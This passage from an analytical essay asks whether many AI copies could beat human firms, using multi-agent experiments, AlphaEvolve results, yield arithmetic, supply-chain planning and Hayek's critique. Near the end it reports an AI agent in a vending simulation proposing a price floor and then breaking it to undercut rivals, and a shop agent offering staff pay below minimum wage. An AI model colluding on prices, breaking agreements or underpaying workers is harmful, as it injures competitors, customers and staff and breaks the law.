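MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example from chess in which numbers did not make up for quality. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, won a game against tens of thousands of people, who voted on each move after four strong players had suggested options. The voters chose from much the same suggestions, so their mistakes were presumably far from independent, although a single game is weak evidence.

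Copies may be more useful for checking than for averaging. In the Bun port, the reviewing copies saw only the changed code, without the author's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. One noticed that some code would release the same memory twice, even though it compiled. The finished port still introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Copies with similar habits might well all overlook a mistake like that, but the test suite also failed to catch these faults, and human reviewers might have missed them too.

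### What happened when researchers added agents

Coordination is another cost. If every member of a group may need to talk to every other, the number of possible links among $n$ members is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Eight agents have 28 possible links between pairs, 32 have 496, and 100,000 have about five billion. Human organisations avoid most of these links by using managers. If each manager directed ten others, 100,000 workers would need about 11,000 managers in five layers, and most messages would travel only one layer at a time. But information can get lost or distorted on the way up.

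Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of one to 32 agents build web applications such as an online shop and a library system. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, but the total kept rising as the team grew, so a single agent was cheapest for a customer who paid by the token. This part of the study measured only token use, so larger teams could still have been worth the money if they produced better software.

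*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough experiment, which tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. It compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one, agents worked separately and the system joined their answers together. In the others, agents reported to a coordinator, debated as equals, or did both. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget. The table gives the single agents' average success rate on each task and the relative change for the best and worst kinds of team.

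| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Across all the tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%. Financial analysis benefited because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third studied operations. In the Minecraft task, each step depended on the last, and a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns. Teams assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. They used much of their budget on messages.

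Larger teams also talked more. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns $T$ (rounds of reasoning and response) that a team of $n$ agents took:

$$T = 2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}$$

On this curve, going from four agents to eight roughly triples the number of turns. Using a team also tended to hurt performance once a single agent could already do more than about 45% of the tasks, and this was the most robust result. If that pattern holds for stronger models, a superhuman AI would gain least from teamwork on tasks it already does well and most on problems still difficult for it.

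There are several reasons not to apply these results directly to a company with 100,000 copies. The largest team had nine agents, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. More importantly, the budget was fixed, so each added agent reduced how much the others could think, whereas the third premise is about a company that adds computing power along with copies. The worst results also reflect a poor choice of organisation. An AI that could choose how to organise its copies would leave the Minecraft recipe to one of them, and the others would add nothing instead of causing a 70% loss.

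Agents may also come to communicate more efficiently. In these experiments they had to write their messages as text. Kim and colleagues suggest that exchanging internal states directly, as Patel's firm would, might change how communication overhead grows with team size. That would help most where agents have a lot to tell one another, as the financial analysts did, but a three-step recipe would still not be worth dividing among them.

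## Giving every component its own full-time engineer

A jet engine has thousands of parts, and a company with enough copies of an AI engineer could assign one to work full-time on each. This might produce a much better engine, even if no copy was smarter than the people who designed the old one. A task as small as a three-step recipe isn't worth dividing among several agents.

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, so this version is a reconstruction. Dwarkesh Patel comes closest in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagines AI data-centre operators who each understand every component in technical depth, and copies of an AI Elon Musk who design a car's batteries and also repair the car at the dealership.

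The strongest version of the argument starts from the scarcity of expert attention. A company puts its best engineers on the few parts that decide whether a product works, and stops improving the rest once they are good enough. A bracket that is 5% heavier than it needs to be may stay that way for twenty years, because anyone able to redesign it has something more urgent to do. The same happens to cutting tools, test software and production steps. Each flaw does little harm, but a large product has thousands of them, and copies of a superhuman AI could work on them all at once without ever stopping.

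Neglected work of this kind exists in software. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude produced more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic, which has a stake in the claim, presents this as work that would not have been done otherwise.

Factories may have a similar backlog. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, puts the productivity of top firms at about three times the average. It suggests that AI could use data from sensors worn by workers to improve processes across whole factories and industries. But some of the difference between firms presumably comes from newer machines or easier markets, and closer attention to each part would not remove that portion.

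### Twenty times the attention

Suppose a product has 10,000 parts and 500 engineers work on them. On average, each part gets two hours of an engineer's 40-hour week. If 10,000 copies of the AI each did the work of one full-time engineer, every part would get twenty times as much. At the Bun port's cost of about $55,000 for each year of engineering work, the copies would cost $550 million a year. A company might pay that for a jet engine that sells in the thousands, but not for most products.

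More attention usually brings smaller and smaller returns. Suppose that each doubling of the effort spent on a part lowers its cost by a fraction $d$. If the company multiplies the effort by $m$, the part's cost falls to this share of what it was:

$$(1-d)^{\log_2 m}$$

Twenty times the effort makes the part about 20% cheaper if $d$ is 5%, and about 4% cheaper if $d$ is 1%. The value of $d$ is unknown for most parts, but it is probably much lower for a bolt than for a new kind of battery.

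The average of 5% is also misleading, because companies don't divide attention equally. Suppose that 2,000 of the parts account for 80% of the product's cost, and that the company divides its engineers in the same proportion. Each expensive part then gets 20% of an engineer's time and each cheap one gets 1.25%. A full-time copy for every part would give the expensive parts five times as much attention and the cheap ones eighty times as much. If each doubling of attention still saved 5%, the whole product would become about 15% cheaper instead of 20%.

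So the parts engineers have neglected most are often the least valuable to improve. The company could assign several copies of the AI to each expensive part, but people have usually studied those parts most closely already.

### When small gains compound

Whether many small improvements amount to a large one depends partly on how they combine. Suppose a product goes through four stages of production, each of which adds $25 to its cost. If each stage cuts the cost it adds by 10%, the product costs $90 instead of $100. A 10% saving at every stage gives a 10% saving overall, however many stages there are.

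The savings compound if each stage also cuts the cost of what it buys from the stage before by 10%. The first stage's $25 then shrinks four times on its way through the factory, the second stage's shrinks three times, and so on. In dollars, the product costs

$$25\,(0.9^4+0.9^3+0.9^2+0.9) \approx 77.4$$

The saving is about 23%. With ten equal stages, it would be 41%.

A stage can spend less on what it buys by scrapping fewer castings or cutting parts from smaller pieces of metal, but these savings have limits. A factory that scraps only 2% of its castings cannot buy 10% fewer just by scrapping less.

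Compounding has a larger effect on yield, the share of products that come out without a defect. Making an advanced computer chip can take more than a thousand steps. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $y$, and one failure ruins the product, the total yield is

$$Y = y^n$$

If a product takes 1,000 steps and each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, only 37% of the products are good. At 99.99%, 90% are good. If the factory's other costs stayed the same, each good product would cost about 59% less.

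An engineer who improved only one step would raise the total yield from 36.77% to 36.80%, which might not cover the engineer's salary. Improving 500 steps would raise it to 58%. A company with few engineers might reasonably leave each step alone, even though improving all of them would transform the business.

But real factories rarely lose products so evenly. If a few bad steps cause most of the defects, human engineers have probably found them already, and improving the remaining steps would help much less. The gains also shrink as the yield approaches 100%. Another tenfold reduction in failures, to 99.999% success per step, would raise the yield only from 90% to 99%.

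Forethought multiplies gains in a similar way to estimate how much AI could increase overall physical production. It assumes that AI direction would make workers about twice as productive and organisations about three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers would double as office workers changed jobs. Together, these changes would increase production roughly tenfold. But the best organisations may do well partly because they have the best workers, in which case multiplying the first two factors counts some of the gain twice. The doubling of the workforce also does not come from better engineering.

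### What AI has found in well-studied components

Mature parts may have little left to improve, and the best evidence on this so far comes from software. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system of the same name that works on one piece of code at a time, much as a full-time engineer might. The system uses a fast language model to try many ideas and a stronger model to suggest better ideas.

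*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure. A programmer first provides instructions, some working code, and an evaluator, which is a program that scores each new version. AlphaEvolve then repeatedly picks earlier versions from a database, prompts language models to change them, and runs each result through the evaluator. It adds only the correct programs with the best scores to the database. It also preserves some variety among the programs, for example in length and complexity, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

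Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, most of which mathematicians had already studied closely. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Some of the improvements were very small. For example, one old problem is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 in eleven dimensions, one more than the previous record.

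AlphaEvolve found larger gains in kernels, short programs that carry out one basic operation on a chip. It sped up an important kernel for training Gemini, Google's main AI model, by 23%, and the FlashAttention kernel by as much as 32.5%. The FlashAttention gain came from changing low-level instructions that engineers don't normally edit, because compilers have usually optimised them heavily already. This fits the idea that people leave some components alone because they lack time, although here they also had reason to expect little gain.

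*CAKE* (2026) reports results from another system for writing kernels. Without seeing the official kernel for a recent type of AI model, an agent wrote one that ran 2.05 times as fast on average across six input sizes. In a second case, it started from an existing kernel and cut the running time by 18 to 23% across 35 input sizes. The gain was larger for the recent type of model, as one would expect if gains shrink the more a problem has been studied, but two cases can't establish a pattern.

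The AI Futures Project replies to doubts about forecasting that the limit need not fall at the human level. The same reply applies to the claim that a part cannot be improved. It is weaker against the claim that improving the part isn't worth the effort, since a bolt could be far from perfect and still not justify a year of anyone's time.

AI systems have improved quickly at this sort of work on an Anthropic test. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

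This doesn't mean that Mythos Preview is thirteen times better than the best engineers could be. The human figure covers at most one working day, and an engineer with three months might get much further. The original code also can't have been very efficient if a person could quadruple its speed in a day. But a company would seldom give a human expert three months to speed up the training of one small model, and the argument is about what happens when this kind of expert time becomes cheap.

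### From a better part to a better product

For the Gemini kernel, Google DeepMind gives both the gain on the component and the gain for the whole system. The kernel became 23% faster, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. By the same reasoning as Amdahl's law, if a component that takes up a share $f$ of the total time becomes $s$ times as fast, the total falls by

$$f\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

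With $s = 1.23$ and a total saving of 1%, $f$ is about 5%, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have shortened training by only about 5%. To train Gemini in half the time, Google would have to speed up much of the other 95%. Someone who expects large gains from full-time copies would agree, and would assign copies to all of it.

AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Machines can run out of memory while their processors still have spare capacity, or the reverse, and the new rule reduces this waste, recovering 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. A hundred savings of that size, each applied to what was left after the others, would halve the computing that Google needs. But it is unclear how many more such savings exist.

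A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported further results, most of them for single components. For Google's Spanner database, AlphaEvolve reduced "write amplification", the amount of data the database writes to storage for each unit it is asked to write, by 20%. In two days, instead of months of intensive human work, AlphaEvolve also found better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory. A dash in the table means that Google DeepMind gives no figure.

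| What AlphaEvolve improved | Gain on the component | Gain for the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini kernel | 23% faster | 1% less training time |
| FlashAttention kernel | up to 32.5% faster | – |
| Assignment of jobs in data centres | – | 0.7% of computing recovered |
| Spanner's storage rules | 20% less write amplification | – |
| Delivery routes at FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient | over 15,000 km saved a year |

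The delivery routes show that a percentage can sound impressive even when the total is small. FM Logistic's earlier routes were already heavily optimised, so 10.4% is a good result. But if both figures refer to the same distance, those routes totalled only about 145,000 km a year, which a few lorries could drive.

Google chose which results to publish, so the list doesn't show how often AlphaEvolve spends days on a component and finds nothing. Google also sells AlphaEvolve, which has been generally available to cloud customers since July 2026, according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

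Gains at Anthropic were also larger for a component than for the whole job. Mythos Preview could make one piece of code run 52 times as fast, but when Anthropic surveyed 130 people on its research teams in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that using the model increased their own output about fourfold. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The two numbers measure different things, but a researcher's job includes choosing what to work on, and faster code does little to help with that choice.

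### Parts that affect one another

A product with 10,000 parts has nearly 50 million pairs of parts. If a change to one part could affect any other, each copy would have to consult the other 9,999 before changing its own part. The copies might spend most of their time on messages, as some of the teams did in the experiments by Kim and colleagues.

However, most pairs of parts never interact. A bolt at the front of a jet engine has almost nothing to do with a seal at the back. If each part directly affected ten others, there would be 50,000 pairs to check, and each copy would have to coordinate with only ten others. Engineers also set the interfaces between parts in advance, including their dimensions and the loads and temperatures they must withstand. Anyone can then redesign a part without asking permission, as long as it still meets the specification.

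Fixed interfaces rule out improvements that require several parts to change together. In a software example from *CAKE*, an existing program started five separate activities on the chip, and the agent replaced them with one large kernel and a short step to reset the output. Part of the speedup came from removing the gaps between activities. Five full-time engineers, each assigned to one activity, could have made all five faster without considering whether they should be separate.

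A company could assign some copies to groups of parts, or to deciding which parts should exist. This would capture more of the gain, but the work would be harder to divide. Properties such as weight, heat and vibration also link nearly all of an engine's parts. A copy that made its own part lighter could shift a vibration to a frequency that cracks a part several stages away.

Saving money on one part can also make the whole product more expensive. Suppose a copy saves $10 by making a part less precisely, but assembly workers then spend an extra $15 of labor fitting it. The copy's records show a saving, but the product costs $5 more. If thousands of copies did this, each could report steady progress while the company lost money.

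The obvious remedy is to judge each change by its effect on the whole product. Google did something like this with its data-centre rule. Its engineers tested candidates on a simulator of the entire system, using records of past jobs, and then measured the result after they introduced the winning rule. An engine maker can simulate stresses and airflow, but it has no simulator that reliably predicts an engine's cost, wear and failures over twenty years of service. Without such a tool, someone has to judge whether a saving on one component is also a saving for the whole product.

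Human companies have this problem too, and often make it worse by giving departments separate budgets. Copies that shared one goal might handle it better, though the agents in the Bun port sometimes worked against one another.

### Chips and other physical parts

Nearly all these results concern code, which a computer can change and test within minutes. Chip design is closer to ordinary manufacturing, because engineers describe a chip in code but a factory has to make it.

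The best-known and most disputed claim in this field comes from a 2021 *Nature* paper. In it, Google researchers reported that a reinforcement-learning system, later named AlphaChip, could arrange the large blocks on a chip in under six hours, and that its layouts were as good as or better than those of human engineers. Critics, including the chip-design researchers Andrew Kahng and Igor Markov, questioned the comparison and argued that older automatic methods could do as well or better. Google's researchers replied that the critics had not trained the system in advance on other chips, as the original work had, and had used much less computing power. The dispute is mostly about the baseline. If a conventional program could produce an equally good layout, AlphaChip's success would be little evidence of an advantage for AI.

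AlphaEvolve's contribution to chip design is smaller and less controversial. It removed unneeded bits from an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Google DeepMind checked that the new version still worked correctly, then included it in a forthcoming chip. But design software that engineers use later in the process independently found the same simplification, so AlphaEvolve's change may have made no difference to the finished chip.

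By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs, and had proposed a circuit that Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean called counterintuitive but efficient. The circuit is good evidence that AI can find hardware improvements that experts would not have tried. But Google DeepMind gives no figure for how much power or space the circuit saved, so it is not good evidence that those improvements are large.

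Other industrial results in the same announcement are improvements to the tools that designers use. Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of chip manufacturing several times faster. Schrödinger, which makes software for discovering drugs and materials, sped up its models of the forces between atoms about fourfold. Faster simulation lets engineers try more designs, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them will make a better product. It is hard to find comparable results for mechanical parts that include a clear baseline and a physical test of the finished product.

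### Testing every change

An engineer who redesigns a turbine blade has to show that the new blade is safe, which can take much longer than the redesign. If 10,000 copies of an AI each proposed one change a week, no engine maker could build and test an engine for every change, and no aviation regulator could review them all.

The company could combine the changes into one new version of the engine and certify that. This spreads the cost of testing over thousands of improvements, but it also gathers their faults in one place. Suppose that each change has one chance in 1,000 of introducing a fault that its own tests miss, and that the faults are independent. A batch of 10,000 changes would contain ten such faults on average. The chance of none at all would be

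$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.000045$$

or about one in 22,000. For a 90% chance of a batch without faults, the chance of a fault in each change would have to be about one in 95,000. The same arithmetic that turns tiny gains in yield into large ones turns tiny risks into near certainties.

When a combined version fails, someone also has to find the change responsible. If only one change is at fault, engineers can test half of the changes, keep whichever half contains it, and repeat, which would take about 14 rounds for 10,000 changes. A software company with good automated tests might finish in an afternoon, but an engine maker might have to build new hardware and run it for weeks in each round.

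Copies could reduce the number of faults by checking one another's work. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its code. The company estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a useful gain on top of skilled human engineers, but the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of those bugs. Anthropic also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it.

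Some improvements need much less testing because they don't change the certified product. Copies could design cheaper packaging, write better inspection software, or find a faster way to move parts around a factory. There are exceptions, since aviation regulators also control how companies make critical parts such as turbine discs. An engine maker would probably introduce cheaper ways of working almost continuously, but save most changes to the engine for a new version every few years.

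## Planning and running a whole supply chain

An engine maker buys many of its parts from other companies, which buy metal, castings and tubing from their own suppliers. Even if every part had its own full-time engineer, an engine could be late because one supplier had ordered too little titanium. A single AI directing the whole chain, or many cooperating copies, might prevent some of these failures. Economists have argued for a century about whether any planner could know or calculate enough to do this well.

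### The bullwhip effect

In many supply chains, small changes in what customers buy become large swings in what factories make. This is called the bullwhip effect. Suppose that a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each sell 100 cases of beer a week and keep one week's sales in stock. For simplicity, deliveries arrive at once. A firm that receives orders for $D_t$ cases this week, after $D_{t-1}$ last week, replaces what it sold and adjusts its stock to the new level. Its own order is

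$$q_t = D_t + (D_t - D_{t-1})$$

Customers then start buying 105 cases a week and continue to do so.

| Cases | Before | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 100 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Retailer orders | 100 | 110 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Wholesaler orders | 100 | 120 | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Distributor orders | 100 | 140 | 80 | 110 | 105 |
| Factory makes | 100 | 180 | 20 | 140 | 100 |
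| Factory makes, if all firms see customer sales | 100 | 125 | 105 | 105 | 105 |

A 5% rise in sales makes the factory nearly double its output one week and almost stop the next. Each firm mistakes its customer's one-off restocking for a lasting rise in demand, so the increase doubles at every stage even though nobody panics. If the firms kept two weeks' sales in stock, the increase would triple at every stage, and the factory would make 505 cases in the first week.

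The last row shows what happens if the retailer shares its sales figures. Every firm then knows that it needs only five more cases in stock, so the factory makes 20 extra cases and returns to normal. A single planner could spread those 20 cases over a month. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue found in 2006 that, among human players, sharing information about stocks reduced the bullwhip effect but did not eliminate it. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) describes how people also hoard and overreact, which makes the swings worse.

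### Language models in the beer game

Croson and Donohue used the beer distribution game, a teaching exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a chain like the one above, and each decides only how much to order every week. They can't talk to one another, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments typically take two weeks. Holding stock costs money, and unfilled orders incur a penalty. The players try to minimise the cost for the whole chain.

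In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language models and ran each version of the 25-week game 30 times. They compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. GPT-4o mini, an older model, had about twice the students' costs. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students', and those of Qwen-3 4B, a small reasoning model, were 77% lower. With a spending limit and shared information about demand, the best version's costs were 80% lower.

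However, identical games could turn out very differently. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644. The retailer's orders varied little between runs, but the distributor's and factory's orders varied a lot, and increasingly so over time, even when customers bought exactly four cases every week. Using the most common of 100 answers from the model did not help. Long and colleagues think the model had no stable policy for managing stock and made systematic errors, such as ignoring beer already on its way. Asking for more answers repeated these errors, as it does with copies that share a misconception.

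Two other remedies reduced costs. A limit on each agent's total spending cut Qwen's average cost by 22% and the cost of its worst run by 45%. Long and colleagues also trained one model to play all four roles, using experience from the whole chain. This reduced the average cost from 1,585 to 952 and the cost of the worst run from 2,847 to 1,353. But when they trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no training.

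This is some of the best evidence that cooperating copies could run a supply chain better than separate firms do, because the copies that did well shared what they had learned but still acted on local information. Running a chain this way would depend on firms handing over their cost data, which competitors and suppliers often refuse to do.

Long and colleagues cite earlier research in which experienced managers did about as well as students at the beer game, but both groups play it badly, which makes them a weak baseline for the AI. In 1989 John Sterman of MIT reported that human teams' costs averaged about ten times those of a simple ordering rule tuned to the game. If the Georgia Tech students did as badly, a saving of 80% would still leave the AI agents' costs at about twice those of the rule.

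### What planning software already achieves

Large companies, unlike students playing the beer game, plan with software, so a superhuman AI would have to improve on people who already use it. Procter & Gamble uses software to set stock levels across its supply chain, and reported that planners using such tools freed $1.5 billion in cash in 2009. UPS estimated that its route-planning software saved about 100 million miles of driving a year.

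For some planning problems, the software can also show the most that a better plan could save. While it searches, it tracks the best plan found so far and a lower bound, which is a cost it has proved no plan can go below. If the best plan costs \$101 million and the bound is \$100 million, no planner, however intelligent, could save more than about 1% on the problem as stated.

How the problem is stated leaves a good deal of room for improvement. Someone has to forecast demand, decide which suppliers to consider and tell the software what each factory can do. If a planner wrongly enters that a factory can't run on Sundays, the software will rule out any plan that uses it on Sundays, even if that plan is better. *Optimizing things in the USSR* mentions a researcher who complained of spending 90% of his time cleaning data and only 10% modelling. An AI's advantage over people with good software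 would probably come from doing this work better. The advantage might be large at companies with poor data, and small where a good team has maintained the same model for years.

### Hayek's objection

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner could have the knowledge that planning requires. Much of that knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as a machine that is idle this week or a ship leaving half empty. Statistics leave out such details, which may have changed by the time the planner's instructions arrive.

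Hayek thought prices solve much of this problem. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without needing to know why. Prices also reveal things that nobody could have reported beforehand. A manufacturer may not know how much tin it could do without until a high price makes it look for alternatives.

The Soviet Union tried to manage without such prices. *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's book about Soviet planners, presents the main problem as allocation, according to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014). A good factory could stand idle because it lacked one input. Targets also caused trouble, because a manager judged by quantity would rather make ten million defective products than 9,999,999 excellent ones.

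An AI planner would have ways to gather and use local information that Soviet planners lacked. Sensors can report the position of a container or the state of a machine every few seconds. A copy of the AI in each warehouse could notice a half-empty ship, ask the captain about it, and either act at once or send the centre a full account. A human executive could read only a summary of ten thousand such reports, but an AI might read them all. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with people who know the local circumstances, and copies on site would partly meet that condition.

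The copies would help less with knowledge that does not yet exist. A copy can't report what a customer would pay if the customer doesn't know, or describe a welder's skill that the welder has never put into words. The planner could experiment with prices, but it would then be learning from a market, much as companies do now.

Companies already plan internally, so the choice between planning and markets is also less stark than Hayek's argument can make it seem. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because finding trading partners and negotiating with them takes time and money. *What fully automated firms will look like* infers that firms staffed by AI copies, which could coordinate internally with very little of either, would grow much larger than today's firms. An engine maker of this kind might buy its main suppliers and plan their work directly.

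### How fast the calculation grows

Even a planner with perfect information would have to work out what to do with it. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, asks how long that would take for a whole economy. He starts with linear programming, a method that finds the best plan when costs and outputs rise in strict proportion. For a plan with $n$ quantities to choose, $m$ constraints and a permitted error of $\epsilon$, the best guarantee for the fastest methods he knew of was a number of steps proportional to

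$$(m+n)^{3/2}\,n^2\,\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

If the constraints grow along with the quantities, the time grows roughly as $n^{3.5}$, so a plan a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long to compute.

In 1983 the Soviet economy had about 12 million distinct products. Software in 2012 could solve a problem of that size on a desktop computer in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumes one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat each product in each place separately. Even with the one-second assumption, a plan covering only a thousand places would take about a thousand years to calculate.

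Accepting a less precise answer helps little, because the permitted error affects the computing time only logarithmically. Relaxing it from one part in a million to one part in a hundred cuts the time by two thirds, which still leaves more than 300 years. Calculating the right prices for firms to trade at is just as hard as calculating the plan. Shalizi also considers dividing the economy into pieces and planning each one separately, but points out that the pieces would then behave much like firms in a market.

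Some of this has changed. The formula gives an upper limit for the worst case, but real plans are mostly sparse, meaning each product directly uses only a few others. Newer solvers exploit this by taking many quick steps instead of a few slow ones. Suppose each of 12 billion quantities appears in ten constraints, making 120 billion entries, and every step goes through all the entries twice. Computers that together processed a trillion entries a second would complete 100,000 steps in under seven hours. With these methods, accepting a rougher answer does save a lot of time. But the 100,000 steps are an assumption, and a difficult problem could need far more.

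Fixed costs are harder to deal with. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much half empty as full, so cost does not rise in proportion to output. No general method solves large problems of this kind quickly, but the AI only has to outperform existing firms and markets, which do not find the best possible plan either.

The computational objection is also much weaker for one supply chain than for a whole economy. Planning a weekly quantity for each of the Trent XWB's 25,000 parts over a year would mean setting 1.3 million quantities, about a tenth of what Shalizi's desktop software could handle. Shalizi thinks planning is possible within limited domains, given good data, and that these domains will grow as computers improve. A firm also has a fairly clear goal in profit, whereas the planner of a whole economy has to decide how many towels are worth giving up for a nappy, and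 citizens disagree about these trade-offs.

### What a perfect planner could not settle

Suppose a supplier makes a product at no cost and sells it through a shop, and customers buy $100 - P$ units when the price is $P$ dollars. A company that owned both businesses would charge \$50, sell 50 units and earn \$2,500. If the businesses have separate owners, the supplier does best by charging the shop \$50 a unit, and the shop then does best by charging customers \$75. They sell only 25 units and earn \$1,875 between them. Both have perfect information and calculate correctly, but they lose a quarter of the possible profit because each maximizes only its own profit.

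The supplier could fix this by charging a flat fee of $1,600 and nothing per unit, and both sides would earn more than before. Companies already use contracts like this, and an AI might find good ones faster or in more complicated cases. But it is hard to agree on the fee when the supplier doesn't know how much the shop can sell and the shop has an incentive to understate it.

Firms conceal information from planners as well as from each other. Suppose a supplier can make only 80% of what its customers want, so it fills 80% of each order. A customer that needs 100 units will order 125. If every customer does this, the supplier can fill only 64% of each order, so they exaggerate further. Anyone who planned new factories based on those orders would build far too many. Shalizi says there is no good mathematical way of dealing with people who lie to the planners. Copies of an AI could inspect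 warehouses and compare records, but only if the owners allowed it.

The conflict could remain even if the same AI ran every firm, because each owner would presumably instruct its copy to serve that owner's interests. The owners could merge their firms, but competition authorities might object, and a merged firm with no rivals could use its superior planning to raise prices.

Other obstacles are physical. A planner that took over the engine industry in early 2026 could have sent scarce tubing to the engines that needed it most, but it could not have quickly replaced mills that had been shut for years. Preventing the shortage would have meant paying for spare capacity before anyone knew about the pandemic or the war. If a disruption has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost \$500 million, it is worth spending up to \$10 million a year to avoid it. A better forecaster would choose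 precautions more wisely but would still sometimes be caught by a disruption nobody had thought of.

### AI agents in business

Tests of AI agents running small businesses include some of these difficulties, such as suppliers and customers who lie. In Vending-Bench 2, built by the company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It chooses stock and prices, negotiates with sometimes dishonest suppliers, and handles late deliveries and refund demands. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

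In a version that Andon Labs reported in summer 2026, three models ran competing vending machines on a busy street and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is about 18% of the estimate for a human. But that figure is for a machine without such rivals, and Andon Labs calculated it instead of having people play, so the comparison is weak evidence of how far behind the models are.

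All three models were buying drinks at \$1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than \$2.15. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to \$2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to undercut both competitors (Reece 2026, citing TechCrunch). Price-fixing like this is usually illegal between human companies, so an AI that was good at it would have an advantage that the law tries to prevent. The episode also suggests that capable agents with separate goals will not necessarily cooperate, even when cooperation would benefit them all.

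Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same kind of work with real goods in Project Vend, where a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. During the first phase, in 2025, Claudius found suppliers for unusual items quickly. But it lost money, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, so Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius.

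Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a more successful second phase, with newer models, better tools and branches in New York and London. Weekly losses largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow a procedure and check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and tripled the number of refunds. The executive used the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

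Employees continued to find ways to fool the agents. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until someone told them that a 1958 American law forbids it. Claudius also offered a member of staff $10 an hour to guard the shop, well below California's minimum wage. Futurism reported that when *Wall Street Journal* reporters tested a similar system at their office, the AI bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. Most shops don't have customers who deceive the manager for fun, but a superhuman negotiator would face suppliers with much more to gain from deceiving it than these employees and reporters had.

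In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna. Luna started with $100,000 and a three-year lease, and it hired human staff, ordered stock and set prices. It predicted a profit within three months, though the founders doubted it, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. After about five months, the shop had a little over $60,000 left. It had taken in around $20,000, and the AI had cost about as much, etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported. Sales averaged about $130 a day, and Luna calculated that the shop needed roughly $500 a day to break even.

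The true loss may have been larger, because Andon Labs probably paid wages or other costs separately. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, citing Bloomberg, gives the rent as \$7,500 a month, so five months of rent and AI bills alone would account for nearly all the money Luna had spent.

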